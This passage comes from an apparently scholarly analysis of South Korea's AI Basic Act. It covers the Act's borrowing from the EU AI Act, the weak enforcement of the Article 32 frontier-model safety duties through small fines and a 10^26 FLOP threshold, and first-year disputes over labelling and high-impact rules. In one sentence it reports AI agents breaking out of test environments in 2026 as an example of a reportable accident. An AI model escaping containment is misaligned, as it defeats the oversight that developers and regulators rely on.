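| Safety duties for large models | Assess and reduce risks, monitor accidents, report to the minister | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the weights | California and the EU, after the AI safety summits | Park's account; some shared wording |
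| Conduct abroad | Covered if it affects the Korean market or users | Covered if the system or its output reaches the EU | Korean telecommunications law | Close wording |
| Research and industry | Training data, data centres, clusters, help for small firms | Test environments and modest help for small firms | Korean industrial policy | The 2019 strategy |

Choi notes correctly that the Korean definition of an AI system resembles both the EU's and the OECD's, but its details are closer to the OECD's. In CSET's translation, it covers systems that infer "predictions, recommendations, and decisions that affect the real and virtual environment". The OECD's original 2019 definition had "real or virtual environments" and did not list "content" among the outputs. The EU's final wording, which Musthafa and Arundhati (2025) quote in full in *Artificial Intelligence Governance Beyond Borders*, refers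 to "physical or virtual environments" and includes "content". The Korean text therefore reads like the OECD's first version with words such as "infers" taken from its 2023 revision. Korea is an OECD member and did not need to borrow any of this from the EU.

The labelling article contains the best sign of direct copying. Article 50 of the EU Act lets an artist disclose a deepfake in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". Article 31 of the Korean Act lets artistic works carry labels in a form that "does not hinder the exhibition or enjoyment", in Park's translation. Two drafters are unlikely to have arrived at such similar wording separately. The rest of the Korean article follows the EU Act less closely. The EU Act requires the makers of generators to mark their output and the publishers of deepfakes to label them. The Korean Act puts both duties on a single class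 of "AI business operators", in two paragraphs that largely overlap, which Park considers a drafting mistake. Ordinary users, who make most deepfakes, have neither duty under the Korean Act.

Korea took from the EU the method of listing sensitive uses of AI and attaching duties to them, but the lists differ. Korea's list has separate entries for drinking water and nuclear facilities, and it defines several fields by reference to Korean statutes, such as the Energy Act and the Traffic Safety Act. It has no separate entry for migration, the courts or elections, which the EU includes. Park traces the term "high-impact" to Canada's proposed AI and Data Act, which lapsed without passing in January 2025, eleven days after the Korean vote.

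Colorado enacted its AI Act in May 2024, fifteen months after the first merged Korean bill, so the Act could have influenced only later changes to the Korean text. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* places the Korean law "in the footsteps" of both the EU and Colorado Acts, but the similarities between the Korean and Colorado laws may come from a common European model.

The safety duties for large models, in Article 32, have both American and European sources. According to Park, the article drew partly on California's SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Like that bill, it refers to AI safety incidents (some English translations say "accidents"). It also refers to the "cumulative" computation used in training, which is the EU's expression. The article leaves the computation threshold to a decree, which later set it at the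 American figure.

### Who counts as a user

The Korean Act differs most from its European model in whom it protects. Apart from the impact assessment, its duties protect "users", meaning those who receive an AI product or service. The EU Act protects people a system affects, whether or not they use it.

Suppose a developer sells software that ranks job applicants, and a retailer uses it to hire staff. Under the EU Act, both companies have duties that protect the applicants. Under the Korean Act, as the ministry interprets it in its guidelines, the retailer is the user because it receives the product, so the developer must inform and protect the retailer. 양승엽 (2025) points out in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* that an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects has to look to other laws, chiefly the privacy statute PIPA, whose Article 37-2 gives people rights over automated decisions.

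Park attributes this to bureaucratic history. Responsibility for AI fell to the half of MSIT that descends from the old communications ministry, which regulated telephone companies. Telecommunications law protects subscribers against a carrier they cannot easily leave, and the AI Basic Act treats customers of AI companies in much the same way, although a hospital or bank buying AI usually has plenty of bargaining power. The clause on conduct abroad supports this explanation. Korea's Telecommunications Business Act already applied, in nearly the same words, to foreign conduct that affects the Korean market or users, although Linklaters' *Korea's Won?* calls the AI Basic Act's reach "EU-esque". Lawmakers who copied Europe's subject matter seem to have adapted it to the pattern of Korean telecommunications law, which is roughly what Teubner would expect of a legal irritant.

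### What Korea left behind

The developer of the hiring software also has little to do before the sale in Korea. In Europe it must check the system against every requirement, sign a declaration and register the system in a public database. In *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*, 고 (2026), an official in Korea's trade ministry, describes the EU Act as the first comprehensive AI law to make conformity assessment compulsory for high-risk systems. 고 also doubts that such procedures fit easily with world trade rules designed for physical goods. As an exporting country, Korea has reason to take that objection seriously.

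In Korea, the developer decides whether its system is high-impact. If unsure, it may ask the minister to confirm, an option the EU Act lacks. It then writes its plans, arranges human oversight, keeps its records and starts selling. It makes no formal declaration that the system complies, so an official who later investigates can ask for the records but has no signed statement to check them against.

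Korea also did not adopt notified bodies, the independent assessors that European governments authorise to check products. This matters little because few systems in the EU's listed fields need an outside check, and Korean law already requires approval for many medical devices.

The lack of a database like the EU's is a bigger loss. The EU requires a company to register a system in a listed field even if the company judges it not to be high-risk, so researchers, reporters and regulators can see which companies have made that judgment. A Korean company that decides its system is not high-impact does not have to tell anyone, and MSIT has no list of such companies to help it choose which to inspect.

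Of the parts that come from Europe, the fines shrank most. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the high-risk duties. A company with sales of 10 trillion won would risk a fine of up to 300 billion won there and at most 30 million won in Korea, one ten-thousandth as much. The Assembly had already put turnover-based fines into PIPA, so it chose the small fine in the AI Act deliberately.

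Korea replaced some of this compulsion with an incentive of its own. State bodies that buy high-impact AI must give priority to products whose makers have carried out an impact assessment. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* describes this use of public procurement as relatively novel. Companies that sell to schools or city governments may well care more about losing contracts than about a fine of 30 million won, but the incentive does not apply to companies with only private customers.

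### Is it a Brussels effect?

Park is certain that Korea modelled its rules on the EU Act and made them less strict, but attributes that choice to the interests of Korean officials and campaigners. Law firms also see European influence, mostly because the laws are similar. Linklaters, for example, finds the Korean Act's tiers "reminiscent" of the EU's. In *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one*, MLex says only that the EU Act partly inspired the process.

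Seth Hays, who runs the consultancy APAC GATES, sees no sign of a Brussels effect. *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map*, Andrews's article for the privacy association IAPP, quotes him as saying that the Korean law deals with immediate concerns of the population, whereas the EU Act over-regulates. His main example is the labelling of AI-generated content. Police were then partway through a seven-month crackdown on sexual deepfakes, and one study had found that 53% of the people shown in deepfake pornography were Korean. This explains very well why Korean lawmakers wanted a labelling rule, but they could still have taken the wording from Europe, and the labelling article has the clearest trace of the European text.

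Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer quoted in the same article, said the duties for high-impact and large-scale AI resemble those in the EU Act, but he expected them to have less effect at first because so much depended on later decrees.

Others place the Act between two models. Choi, who heads the Korean Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law, writes that its concepts refer to international discussions, including the EU Act, but that it then took a "unique path" between American reliance on private companies and European regulation. 양승엽 likewise sees a mixture that leans towards promoting industry. This description fits the statute as a whole. The main duties on companies take up only six of its 43 articles (Articles 31 to 36), and ITIF calls Korea the first country to combine national strategy, industrial policy and regulation of AI in one statute. But those duties draw heavily on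 European rules, which had almost no influence on the promotional chapters.

Jungmi Bang of Myongji University compares the Korean and EU Acts article by article in *Regulatory Governance of AI in the Generative AI Era* (2026) and finds that their similar categories reflect different philosophies. Europe tries to prevent harm before a system is sold, while Korea relies more on companies regulating themselves. "High-impact" sounds milder than "high-risk", so it spares companies both stigma and cost. According to Bang, the Korean term is also vague, possibly enough to breach the country's constitutional principle that laws must be clear. Bang also warns that human supervisors could become a "liability lightning rod". If the law requires a human to supervise the system, a court may blame the doctor or personnel officer who approved its output instead of the company behind it.

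These arguments are based on legal texts, and no Korean court has tested them yet. Bang slightly overstates the contrast between the two lists, crediting the EU with greater certainty because it names the high-risk sectors directly. The Korean Act also names ten. Its vagueness comes from the additional requirement of "significant" impact and the power to add fields by decree.

In comments the journal published alongside the article, one reviewer objected to a passage that treated the Brussels effect in AI regulation as a fact, calling the effect still "speculative rather than established". The objection is fair for claims about the effect worldwide, but it applies less to the narrower claim that Korean drafters copied particular clauses.

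Much of the disagreement arises because "Brussels effect" can refer to two different claims. Articles 31 and 33 to 35 are a reasonably clear case if the term means only that a foreign legislature enacts EU-style rules, but there is little evidence that Europe's market power brought them about. The main pressure for European rules came from Korean lawyers' and citizens' groups, who admired those rules, and from a ministry that wanted jurisdiction over AI, rather than from multinationals. Kahn-Freund's account of organised interests therefore explains more here than Bradford's account of market size.

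Comparing dated drafts would mostly settle whether Korea copied European rules. The European Parliament added the fundamental-rights impact assessment to its version of the EU Act in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on the compute presumption for general-purpose models that December. If Korean bills adopted each idea a few months later in similar words, that would be strong evidence of copying. If a Korean draft contained an idea first, that would be evidence against it. The relevant Korean documents are the July 2021 bill, the merged bill of February 2023, the 19 bills of 2024, the minutes of the subcommittee that merged them, and the Assembly staff's August 2024 review report.

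It is harder to establish why Korea borrowed these rules. The drafts that MSIT's task forces wrote between 2020 and 2023 would help, especially any showing what the ministry planned to regulate before it saw the Commission's proposal. If the early drafts contain only research support and the "allow first" principle, then Europe and its Korean admirers probably supplied both the wording and the idea of regulating hiring and credit software. If drafts from 2020 already listed such fields, that would suggest the ministry wanted these rules anyway and used the EU text to save time, which Watson thought was the most common kind of borrowing.

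## Can Korea enforce its safety duties on frontier models?

Article 32 is the short provision of the AI Basic Act aimed at companies like OpenAI and Google. When the compute used to train an AI system reaches a threshold set by decree, the company must identify, assess and mitigate the system's risks throughout its life. It must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and send the results to the science minister, who decides how companies should carry out these duties.

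The science ministry, MSIT, can investigate a breach, order the company to fix it, and fine a company that ignores the order. That makes Article 32 stronger than the duty to cooperate in Japan's 2025 Act. But the fine is tiny for any company that can afford to train such a model, and the ministry may have trouble imposing it.

### A number from a revoked order

The Ministry of Science and ICT's press release *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites progress in the technology and overseas practice, in particular "the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard", as reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A note compares this threshold with the EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26.

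The American standard began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report its training, its protection of the model's weights, and its adversarial test results to the federal government. California's legislators used the same threshold in SB 1047, the vetoed bill that partly inspired Article 32, and in the frontier law that replaced SB 1047.

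President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day before Korea promulgated the AI Basic Act. MSIT's first draft decree still used the number Korea had borrowed from the order. MSIT showed the draft to Korea's presidential AI committee that September, more than seven months after the revocation and before California's governor had signed the new state law.

The threshold of 10^26 FLOP was convenient for Korea. Park notes that no Korean model had reached it when the decree took effect, so the safety duties applied to no domestic developer. Europe's threshold is ten times lower and would have left Korean developers much less room to grow.

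### Which models does Article 32 catch?

Compute is only the first of the decree's conditions. A system must:

- have used at least 10^26 FLOP in training, counted cumulatively
- use state-of-the-art AI technology
- carry risks that could have a broad and significant effect on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

Eichen explains that a system must meet all of the decree's criteria for the safety duties to apply. The criteria other than compute can therefore only exempt systems that pass the compute threshold. If meeting any one criterion were enough, they would also cover a developer that reached the frontier with less compute. Even a developer far above the threshold of 10^26 operations can argue that the duties don't apply because its safeguards keep the risk from being broad or significant.

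The Act mentions only compute, so a campaigner could argue that the extra conditions unlawfully exempt systems the National Assembly meant to cover. The argument seems reasonable, but it is hard to see who would have standing to bring the case.

In early 2026, Park thought that only a few American models would cross the compute threshold. Park cited projections by the research group Epoch AI of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but called such forecasts speculative.

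That caution now looks wise. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

Most of the year's models from one of the world's leading developers fall outside Article 32. The EU would presume that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider would have to rebut that presumption. In Korea, the provider would have no duties under Article 32 for the same model, even if it were the most capable one on the market.

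MSIT also cannot correct this case by case. Under the EU Act, the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, and it must publish a list of systemic-risk models. Korea's Article 32 provides for neither, and MSIT does not seem to have stated publicly which models it regards as covered. Developers judge for themselves whether their models qualify, and the ministry's safety guideline gives them three months from that judgment to file their documents. The deadline therefore never starts for a developer that never decides its model qualifies.

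### What the guideline adds

Article 32, like Article 55 of the EU Act, does not define an adequate risk assessment. Most of the substance is in the guideline, which Eichen summarises. A developer must look for risks using research, past incidents and adversarial tests, and must update its assessment every quarter. The assessors must come from several disciplines and work independently of the development, business and marketing teams. They weigh, among other things, how severe and likely each harm is and how well the company could manage it. Plans to reduce greater risks go through a stricter approval process, and the developer must repeat the assessment afterwards to see whether the plan worked.

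The developer needs a dedicated accident response team and written criteria for what counts as an accident. It has 24 hours from learning of an accident to tell MSIT, seven days to send a first report on its response, and 15 days to report how it resolved the matter. The guideline's examples of accidents include harmful outputs, leaks of personal information and loss of control. An AI agent breaking out of a test environment, as agents at OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, would therefore seem to count if the model met the decree's conditions and the incident affected users or the market in Korea.

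The 24-hour deadline is shorter than any in the European Code of Practice, whose shortest is two days. In other respects Korea requires less. A signatory to the Code sends its safety report to the AI Office by the time a model goes on sale. A developer in Korea could sell a model for a full quarter before the ministry received anything, though it must file again within a month if it discovers a new risk or modifies the model in a way that raises the risk. Article 32 also has no equivalent of the European duty to protect model weights from theft.

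Under the guideline, a business that substantially modifies someone else's covered model may take on the developer's duties. Eichen's examples include altering a third or more of the parameters, fine-tuning that changes the model's scope or risks, and building the model into a high-impact system. A Korean firm that adapted a very large American model could therefore become subject to Article 32 without having trained the original.

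It is less clear how much of this is legally binding. Eichen describes the guidelines as interpretive rather than binding. The Act tells developers to monitor and respond to accidents but does not mention reporting each one, so a developer that missed the 24-hour deadline could argue that the deadline was advice rather than a duty. That argument would be weaker for anything in the ministerial notice, because Article 32 expressly tells the minister to issue one. Park, who generally thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the guidelines' obligations broad and ambiguous and wants the ministry to refine them.

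Even so, the ministry could define a breach of Article 32 without much difficulty if it focused on whether a developer submitted any test results, which it could check without experts. It would need experts to judge whether the developer's tests for cyberattack skills were good enough.

### Who has the evidence?

MSIT's investigative powers cover the safety duties. Chambers' *A New Era for AI* lists both the safety measures and the submission of results as possible subjects of investigation, and Shin & Kim reads the Act the same way. Officials may request data and carry out inspections.

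The first difficulty is proving that Article 32 applies, because its threshold is 10^26 operations of training compute and the developer has the training logs. Kaplan's remark about inflated estimates suggests that outside estimates could be far off. A few companies may reveal that they crossed the threshold, because California's law uses the same one. A company that publishes a safety framework as a frontier developer under that law comes close to conceding that it met Korea's threshold too.

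MSIT has little leverage over a developer that refuses to hand over its records. According to Chambers, MSIT can issue an order only after confirming a violation, and it may need the records to confirm one. Cooley includes refusing an inspection among the acts that can lead to a fine, but Article 43, which covers fines, has only three grounds: failing to tell users in advance about AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying an order. A developer that refuses to cooperate with an investigation into its risk assessments could avoid the order on which any fine would depend. In Europe, ignoring a request for information is itself a ground for a fine.

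MSIT can learn something without the developer's help, because Korea's AI Safety Institute tests models. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reports that the institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models by early August, but none before release. Korea has no legal or institutional channel for the state to receive a model for inspection before release. In the United States, five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, take part in pre-release evaluations by a centre in the Commerce Department.

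When the newspaper asked about this, the ministry pointed out that few governments publish evaluations of commercial models, and that Korea's institute had done so for Kakao's model Kanana. That is to its credit, but it doesn't address the newspaper's question. Tests on a released model can show that it helps with cyberattacks, but not how much compute went into it or whether an independent team assessed it before release.

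The missing channel also weakens a favorable comparison between Korean law and American proposals. In September 2026 American executives were calling for slower frontier development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed checkpoints at which outsiders would evaluate each new level of capability. 윤 (2026), in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*, observed that Korea had already drawn a "danger line" in law. 윤 acknowledged that the details differ, but the difference is large, because Korean law leaves developers to check themselves.

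### What a breach costs

A company that breaches Article 32 can be fined only if it disobeys an order from MSIT to correct the breach. The table shows the first legal consequence of breaking each of the Act's main duties, based on Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) and, for the impact assessment, on Park.

| Duty | First consequence of a breach |
|---|---|
| Tell users in advance that a service uses generative or high-impact AI (Article 31) | Fine |
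| Label AI-generated output (Article 31) | Corrective order |
| Assess and mitigate a large model's risks and submit the results (Article 32) | Corrective order |
| Keep a risk plan, human oversight and records for high-impact AI (Article 34) | Corrective order |
| Try to assess the effect on fundamental rights (Article 35) | None |
| Appoint a domestic representative (Article 36) | Fine |

Oddly, Korea can fine a foreign developer straight away for failing to name a contact person in Seoul, but not for failing to check whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

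The maximum fine in Korea is 30 million won, about $21,000. For a developer with a yearly turnover of $10 billion, the EU's maximum of 3% would be $300 million, or 11 days' turnover. The Korean maximum is about 14,000 times smaller, equal to a little over a minute's turnover. In Korea, the company can also wait for an order before deciding whether it is worth obeying.

The threshold makes this worse because it selects the companies that such a fine cannot hurt. The 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example, which uses 30,000 chips for a little over three months, would cost about $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. The maximum fine is less than one six-thousandth of that. Quarterly assessments by an independent team would cost a company far more than the fine for defying the ministry.

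Even if MSIT could issue a new order and impose the maximum fine every month, the fines would total only about $250,000 a year.

A suspension order might worry a developer more than the fine. Cooley writes that MSIT can suspend a service that threatens safety, which would be a real loss for a company with many paying customers in Korea. But the penalty for disobeying such an order is the same fine as for any other, so its force depends on the company's willingness to obey. A company could also ask a court to suspend the order, as Coupang successfully did for the orders that accompanied its privacy fines.

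*South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a paper from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that the maximum fine would mean little to most medium-sized and large companies. It recommends raising the fine and phasing in enforcement.

Article 32 clearly fails the enforceability test on cost. The penalty is too small to matter to any company the article now covers, since no Korean model has reached the threshold and the few foreign developers above it are very rich. Article 32 is enforceable in form, because it has a way to establish a breach and a penalty for one, but in practice it is symbolic for the companies it was written for. MSIT is not yet trying the procedure, since the grace period postpones nearly all investigations and fines until at least January 2027.

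### A representative in Seoul

Korea's answer to the problem of distance is to make foreign companies appoint someone within reach. Article 36 applies to AI businesses with no address or place of business in the country, and a company must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of these conditions:

- total sales of at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in the previous year
- sales of AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) in the previous year
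- an average of at least a million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year
- a past fine for disobeying an order under the Act.

In the ministry's November 2025 draft, the fourth condition covered companies that MSIT had asked for data after an AI incident. Under the weaker final version, a small foreign developer whose model caused an accident in Korea would need a representative only after defying an order.

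Europe also requires foreign providers to appoint representatives, but Korea had its own model in earlier laws. *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, by the lawyer 이수경 (2026), traces the requirement to Korea's Network Act, its telecommunications law and PIPA. The representative submits the results required by Article 32 of the AI Basic Act, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and supports compliance with the high-impact duties, including by checking that documents are accurate and up to date. If the representative breaks the law while doing this work, the Act treats the breach as the company's own.

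The representative's three listed tasks do not include answering an investigation. Cooley says the representative must respond to government inquiries, but 이수경 writes that the three tasks are the only ones. If 이수경 is right, a foreign company could have a representative in Seoul and still have nobody there with a duty to hand over training records. The EU Act, by contrast, requires representatives to give the AI Office information on request.

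The decree sets the fine for failing to appoint a representative at 20 million won, about $14,000, for a first, second or third offence. 이수경 reads this as strict, because Korean fines normally rise with repetition and this one starts near the maximum. Companies could equally treat it as a fixed price for not appointing a representative.

Several foreign companies seem not to have reported a domestic representative so far. On 7 August 2026, more than six months after the Act took effect, Anthropic was the only one that had, according to 이나연 (2026), in *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동*. The ministry was looking into why the others were late, urging them to comply, and planning a meeting with foreign AI companies before the end of the year. It already had informal working contacts with them.

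Anthropic's appointment of a representative under Article 36 is encouraging but proves little about whether Korea can enforce the safety duties in Article 32. The duty to appoint a representative depends on sales and user numbers, while the safety duties depend on compute, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 are too small to trigger them. Anthropic's representative in Seoul may therefore seldom have safety results to file. A company that opens a Korean office does not need a representative, but the ministry can then send its orders to that office.

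### The ministry's defence

MSIT has been open about preferring light rules. In its press release on the draft decree, it described its aim as promoting AI rather than regulating it, with only the minimum necessary requirements. It promised a helpdesk, expert advice, and money towards verification and impact assessments. It also let companies count compliance with certain other laws, such as the one on digital medical products, to avoid duplicating work.

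Korea has a better reason to be lenient towards frontier developers than a general wish to help industry, because it needs only a copy of work they already do. Companies that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP must assess risks for the EU, and in most cases for California as well. If sending Korea a copy takes almost no effort, most of them will probably do it, and a large fine would add friction without improving safety. Korea also depends on foreign companies for the most advanced models. Park reports that the Korean government has weighed American companies' views with trade relations and continued access to their technology in mind.

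Korea can rely on the EU and California to enforce safety duties on frontier models as long as they keep doing so. That reliance fails when a developer does no business in either place, or when a risk is particular to Korea, such as a model's ability to attack Korean banking software. In those cases the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) would have to act alone, with a maximum fine of $21,000.

Doubts about the Act have also come from inside the government. The National AI Action Plan, which the presidential AI committee finalised in February 2026, criticises the Act's regulatory provisions and draft rules for lacking "clarity, equity, enforceability, and international consistency". Park, who sits on the committee, reproduces the changes it then asked MSIT to make. They would protect everyone AI affects, not only "users", and divide duties more sensibly between developers and the businesses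 that use their systems. They do not include higher fines. The committee seems to have wanted rules that companies could follow more easily, which would not necessarily make them easier for the state to enforce.

Organised demand for stricter enforcement comes mainly from citizens' groups. *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025) reports that when the ministry published the draft decree, civil society called the regulation "virtually non-existent" and industry replied that it would harm competitiveness. The two sides said little to each other about frontier models in particular. Korean industry has little reason to fight Article 32 because no Korean developer has to comply with it, but nobody in Korea has yet suffered the kind of harm that made politicians demand large privacy fines.

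### A bill to designate dangerous models

Some legislators are now trying to extend the AI Basic Act's reach. On 3 August 2026, Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party and nine colleagues introduced an amendment that would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety, and build a system for responding to cyber threats from them (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). The sponsors argue that current law contains only general provisions on high-impact AI and deals poorly with high-risk models. Their argument leaves out Article 32, which is understandable given what the article covers.

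In June, Kim Hyun of the ruling Democratic Party introduced a bill to address a related gap. It would require companies to limit in advance what an AI agent may do and to manage the security risks of connecting it to outside systems.

These were among nine amendments that members introduced in about six weeks. On 7 August, two were still open for public comment and seven were before the science committee. No vote on the designation bill appears to have followed by early December, and its prospects are uncertain. Its sponsors belong to the opposition, which held eight of the science committee's 20 seats in March. But *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that on 6 November the presidential AI committee decided that the government should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. The committee also called for a separate statute on defence and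 security, so a bill about commercial models that threaten national security could end up either as an amendment to an existing law or in the new statute.

Designation would let the government apply the safety duties to a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, as the European Commission can. It would no longer depend on the developer's own judgment of whether its model counts. But the reported outline contains no new penalty, so unless the Assembly also amends Article 43, a developer that ignored its designation would risk a fine of 30 million won.

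## What happened to Korea's high-impact and labelling rules in their first year?

Article 32 may apply to only a handful of foreign companies, but the AI Basic Act's notice, labelling and high-impact duties cover ordinary Korean businesses, such as a shop with a chatbot or a developer of hiring software. In the first ten months, companies sent the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) hundreds of questions about them. The ministry began rewriting the rules while fines were still suspended.

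### A grace period without an end date

The duties have applied since 22 January 2026, and the grace period delays only their enforcement. MSIT has postponed investigations and fines, except in cases of serious social harm, and in practice this also delays most corrective orders.

The exception fits badly with the high-impact rules, which are meant to prevent harm. If a clinic uses diagnostic software whose developer has written no risk plan and arranged no human oversight, the developer is in breach from the first day. Under the ministry's policy, however, officials would normally investigate only after a patient had been seriously harmed.

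A period of "at least one year" can end no earlier than 22 January 2027 and has no latest end date. This wording had not changed by late October, according to 박 (2026), *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의*. The ministry published a draft notice on the duties of high-impact AI businesses in March and the draft safety notice for Article 32 in July, but had issued neither in final form by 29 October.

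서울신문 reported in *"AI 늦출 여유 없다"* (2026) that the government had also started revising its guidelines on what counts as high-impact AI, aiming for January 2027 and promising publication by the middle of the year at the latest. If MSIT began fining companies in late January, it might be applying criteria it was about to replace. It could still end the grace period for the simplest duties, such as appointing a domestic representative, and extend it for the rest. Some extension, announced or not, looks more likely than a sudden start to enforcement.

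### What companies asked

MSIT runs a support desk for the Act through the Korea Software Industry Association. The desk had received 461 online consultations by September 2026, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (조, 2026). Of these, 212 (46%) concerned transparency, meaning the notices and labels that Article 31 requires, and 117 (25%) concerned whether a system was high-impact.

That is fewer than three consultations per working day, and the figure counts consultations, not companies. The consultations show which parts of the Act confuse businesses that want to follow it, but not how many businesses comply, because a company that has decided to ignore the Act has no reason to contact the desk.

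The questions about high-impact status arise largely because the Act requires a system to have a "significant" impact as well as to be used in a listed field. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, said that people can judge significance differently and that the criteria belong in the Act or a binding decree instead of a ministerial notice. The government is revising a guideline, which is quicker but ranks below a notice.

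### The invisible label

A company that generates text, images or sound with AI can choose between a label that people can perceive and a mark that only machines can read, such as metadata in the file. Only deepfakes need a label that people can clearly recognise. The ministry's guidelines also require a company that uses an invisible mark to tell people at least once, in words or speech, that AI made the content.

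If the owner of an app that makes product photographs for online shops labels them with metadata to keep the pictures clean, the app must still display a notice. Lawyers complain that this makes the invisible option nearly useless. The ministry requires the notice because nobody can see metadata, but the notice may not reach the people who need it. It appears inside the app, so it reaches the shopkeeper, who already knows that AI made the picture, but not a customer who later sees the picture on a social network.

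The guidelines partly address this problem by treating files that leave a service more strictly than content that stays inside it. According to the International Trade Administration, a chatbot or game can rely on logos, pop-ups or explanations on the screen, while content that users can download or share should carry clearer labelling or identification.

Even a well-made label can be lost when content is distributed. Park Ji-yeon, who heads the technology and media group at the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, pointed out in November that the Act does not clearly oblige social networks or streaming services to keep the labels on content they distribute. 홍 (2026) reports in *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백* that Park wants a separate law on platforms, because the company that applies a label is usually not the one that must preserve it.

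The company required to label an image may also be unable to do so. The photo app probably rents its model from a developer, and an invisible watermark often has to be added when the model produces the image. The Korean Act still puts the same duty on both companies, whereas the EU Act divides it between them. Jeong Won-jun, a researcher at the law firm Lee & Ko, told 김미정 (2026), in *EU, AI법 투명성 구체화*, that Korea should also divide the duty and should ask platforms to preserve the marks. Otherwise, Jeong argues, exporters will have to build separate labelling systems for Korea and Europe, and Korea's light rules will end up costing its companies more.

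At a briefing in August, lawyers from the firm Hwawoo explained that a game studio that uses a commercial AI tool to draw concept art is only a user of the tool, so it may not have to label the art. If the studio puts an AI character into the game for players to talk to, it becomes a business operator and must provide a label. One question was whether every screenshot a player takes would then need a watermark. Jeong Ho-seon of Hwawoo thought this would be excessive and nearly impossible technically, and advised a general notice on the loading screen plus internal logs of AI use, according to 문 (2026), in *"AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?"*. The advice is sensible, but authorities don't have to accept a law firm's reading.

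Two of the bills now before the National Assembly would settle some of these disputes by borrowing more from Europe. Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party proposes that developers apply machine-readable marks and that businesses offering services apply labels people can read. Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party proposes an exemption for AI that only assists with standard editing, or that does not substantially change the data a user supplied or its meaning (박수형, 2026, *"생성형AI 표시 의무 일부 완화"*). Article 50 of the EU Act exempts systems that perform "an assistive function for standard editing" or do not substantially alter the input data or its "semantics". Kim's two conditions match these almost word for word and in the same order. Kim gives a domestic reason for the exemption, the burden on artists and studios that use AI for colour correction or backgrounds, but the wording very probably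 comes from the EU Act.

### The bank that provides loans

A bank that builds its own AI to score loan applicants may be able to argue that the Act does not apply to it. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (김, 2026) reports that Kang Ji-won, also of Bae, Kim & Lee, raised this example at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November.

The argument depends on the word "provide". As the lawyer Lee Gwang-wook sets out in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026), the Act recognises two kinds of AI business operator. A developer builds AI and provides it. A deployer takes AI that another business has provided and uses it to offer AI products or services. The bank can then reason as follows:

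- It is not a developer, because it has provided its AI to nobody. What the customer receives is a loan.
- It is not a deployer, because no other business provided the AI.
- The Act's duties fall on AI business operators, so the bank has none. It need not tell applicants that AI scores them.

The bank can also argue that its credit scoring is internal, since the rules on notices and labels exempt AI used only for a business's internal work.

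Kang argued that the law should not leave room for the bank's argument, but did not claim that the bank would win. The best argument against the bank is that the Act names loan screening as a high-impact field. If every lender that writes its own software were exempt, much of that entry would have no effect, so a judge would have good reason to reject that reading. But a judge will decide the question only if someone brings a case, and MSIT is generally not bringing any.

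If a competitor bought the same model from a software company, that company would count as a developer and have to plan for risks and keep records, though it would owe those duties to the competitor and not to the applicant. Oddly, even those duties may not apply when the bank builds the model itself.

The missing notice matters more to applicants than the missing paperwork. Kang argues that people can challenge a decision or seek redress only if they know AI took part in it. PIPA's rights over automated decisions cover only fully automated ones, so they may not apply if a loan officer signs the decision.

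A human signature doesn't clearly settle whether an AI system is high-impact under the AI Basic Act either. If officers at one bank depart from the AI's score in a third of cases, and officers at another do so in one case in a hundred, the AI has far more influence at the second bank, even though people make every final decision at both. Whether the AI is high-impact depends on its influence, but the Act does not say how much influence is enough. Kang finds similar doubts about insurance premiums, automated investing and personnel decisions other than hiring. Kang wants the list of high-impact uses to be precise enough for companies to know in advance whether they are covered, but does not want all of these uses added to it.

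### Two amendments and many bills

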